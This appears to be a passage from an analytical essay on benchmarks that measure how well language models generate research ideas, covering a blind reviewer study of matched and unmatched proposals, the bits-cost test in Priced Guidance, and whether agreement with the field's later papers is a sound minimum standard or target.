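The agents' prompt required each proposal to be new and excluded incremental tuning of an earlier paper. Researchers in the field followed no such rule. In automated research, 3.4% of the 2026 papers shared an approach with an earlier paper, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% of DeepSeek's proposals. Zhong and colleagues note that research groups often continue their own work from one year to the next. Some of the gap in idea matching may therefore exist because the agents followed their instructions.

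### Were the unmatched proposals any good?

A proposal that matches no 2026 paper could be a poor idea or a good one that everybody missed. To find out which was more common, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven people with experience of peer review to assess 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Half of the proposals had a matching paper, and half of the papers had a matching proposal. Every document got two reviews. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

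| Documents | Contribution | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched proposals | 45.5 | 66.2 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Unmatched proposals | 45.1 | 61.5 | 46.6 | 37.9 |
| Matched papers | 53.5 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 50.0 |
| Unmatched papers | 54.5 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 49.0 |

Proposals scored 15 points lower than papers on expected success among the matched documents and 26 points lower among the unmatched ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

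However, the comparison with papers is unfair to the proposals. Reviewers saw each document's title and abstract, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked, while a proposal can only predict that it will. The paper on reusing experts, for instance, reports a 26% improvement in reuse. Reported results would raise the papers' scores most on expected success, where the gap was largest. They also make the source easy to guess, and reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. If reviewers trust AI-written ideas less, that would also lower the proposals' scores.

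Comparing the two groups of proposals avoids most of these problems, since neither had results to report. Unmatched proposals scored 7.6 points lower on expected success but only 1.3 points lower overall, and they scored the same on contribution. If individual ratings typically vary by about 30 points, which is plausible on a five-step scale, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 7.6 points about one time in twelve. The ratings therefore give some evidence that the unmatched proposals were less likely to work, but no evidence that reviewers thought them less worth doing.

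Reviewers may also share the field's preferences. They come from the community that produced the 2026 papers, and they used a form modelled on its conference reviews. An approach that nobody in the field is trying may look unlikely to succeed partly because it is unfamiliar. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found a small penalty of this kind for novel grant proposals. The equal contribution scores suggest that reviewers weren't simply rejecting unfashionable problems, but reviewers may still have doubted unfamiliar methods too much. The only way to find out is to try the ideas. Carrying out 20 matched and 20 unmatched proposals would take about 4,100 hours, at the 103 hours per idea that Si and colleagues recorded.

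The same reviews are evidence against ranking models by how many human ideas they match. Llama 4 Scout matched the most and had the lowest overall rating, 22.5. The three models with the highest ratings, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (46.9), Qwen3.8-27B (44.4) and K2 Horizon (42.5), matched the fewest. This is only a rough pattern, since it comes from six models with 16 reviewed proposals each.

In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues describe research taste as a record of what a community chose, and say that neither a high nor a low match by itself implies anything about quality. The data support this view better than the one in their main text, where they treat a low match as a deficit in taste.

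### Credit for another way of solving the problem

A test can loosen the standard by accepting a different method for the same problem. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) uses two language-model judges to compare a model's idea with a published paper. The "Directional" judge requires the same core problem, goal and type of contribution. The method can differ from the paper's if it is concrete and about as plausible. The stricter "Essence" judge also requires the paper's central object and at least a rough version of its defining mechanism.

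A model would almost never hit the target unaided, so the test scores it on a version of Twenty Questions instead of counting hits. The model asks a multiple-choice question and states how probable it thinks each answer is. A second model that has seen a summary of the paper then picks the answer. The first model receives a penalty of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave that answer. The penalty is 1.74 bits for an answer it thought 30% likely and 6.64 bits for one it thought 1% likely. The model keeps asking questions until the judge accepts one of its ideas.

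The total cost K gives a lower bound on the chance of reaching the idea without help. If the model drew the answers at random from its own stated probabilities, it would follow the same path with a probability equal to the product of those probabilities. Other paths could also lead to an acceptable idea, so

P(success without help) ≥ E[2^(−K)]

where E is the average over guided runs, and K includes a charge when the judge accepts an idea only some of the time.

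The targets were 87 papers that each ranked first for the day on Hugging Face's list of popular papers between May and September 2026. Wen, Ma and Liang excluded any paper that one of the models could largely describe from its title. Under the Directional judge, the best model, Claude Opus 5, needed a median of about 47.5 bits. Under the Essence judge, the lowest median was 69.9 bits, from Claude Fable 5.1. At 47.5 bits, the chance of producing one particular paper's direction in a single attempt is at least one in about 200 trillion. That chance is tiny, but most good ideas would be just as improbable if someone had to name them in advance.

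In one run, the target was SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents, organised by a map of how the skills relate. After 48.2 bits, the model had proposed a shared hub in which a language model checks the skills that users contribute, and the looser Directional judge accepted it. The model needed another 15.9 bits to add the map of relations and satisfy the Essence judge.

Opus 5 shows the same pattern across the 74 papers where it passed both judges. It needed an average of 56.8 bits to get the direction right and 15.4 more for the mechanism. Approaches were the harder part in IdeaTaste, but IdeaTaste accepts a match with any of a thousand or more papers, whereas here the model must find one particular problem among everything that deep-learning researchers might study. About 15 of the 56.8 bits came from questions about the paper's subfield and type of contribution, where the rules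 gave all the answers equal probability, so the model's judgment played no part in them. The 15.4 bits for the mechanism are still a lot, equivalent to a chance of about one in 43,000.

The Directional judge is a fairer standard for methods, because it doesn't penalise a sensible alternative and it requires plausibility as well as agreement. But it gives a single verdict, so a failure doesn't show whether the problem was different or the method made no sense. The problem must also still be one addressed in a published paper popular enough to top a daily list, so a better problem that nobody took up can't be a target.

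Wen, Ma and Liang also say that their test measures whether a model could produce an idea at least once in many attempts, not whether it can identify which ideas work. A model might generate the right question alongside billions of others and be unable to pick it out, because choosing among ideas is a separate skill from producing them.

### Agreement as a minimum standard

The best argument for measuring agreement is that researchers know things that papers don't record, such as which instruments work and which ideas a neighbouring laboratory has abandoned. Their choices reflect some of this knowledge. If a system proposes thousands of projects and almost none resembles anything researchers later do, it is more likely to be missing something basic than to be ahead of everyone. In the example of the 100 questions, even the system with perfect judgment agreed with the field more often than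 chance would predict.

Measuring agreement with the field can also reveal narrowness, which is a fault whichever individual questions are best. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, sorted ideas by the kind of opportunity they address and the kind of research they involve. Language models' ideas clustered around connecting existing lines of work and combining methods, while human papers were spread more widely. Similarly, in IdeaTaste, at least 99% of Gemini's proposals in every area and setup were for new methods, and theoretical work was rare among all the models. A field that relied on such a system would neglect whole types of research, even if every proposal were sound.

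For this purpose, the system only needs to beat a baseline, even if it falls well short of the human level. The baseline could be randomly chosen questions or old papers submitted as if they were new. A system that can't beat either has shown no evidence that it can predict where research is going.

### Agreement as a target

Above a minimum level, more agreement with the field isn't necessarily better. A system with a perfect score would propose exactly what researchers were already about to do. It might help them start sooner, but it wouldn't add any new questions. The most valuable suggestion may be one that researchers would otherwise have missed for ten years, and it would score nothing on a test that covers only a short period.

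The field's choices may not be the best available. Rzhetsky and colleagues estimated that biomedical researchers' usual strategy was inefficient for exploring a mature field. The published record also leaves out questions that people pursued without success. A score based on closeness to later papers may penalize unusual ideas, as HindSight's may have done.

Training a system to match the field's choices would make these problems worse. The record of those choices may also become less independent of the systems it is used to test. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers wrote some of the 2026 papers with help from language models, but argue that people still decided to release them. That defence is reasonable for now, but if more researchers start from a model's suggestions, a high score will increasingly reflect agreement between models' choices.
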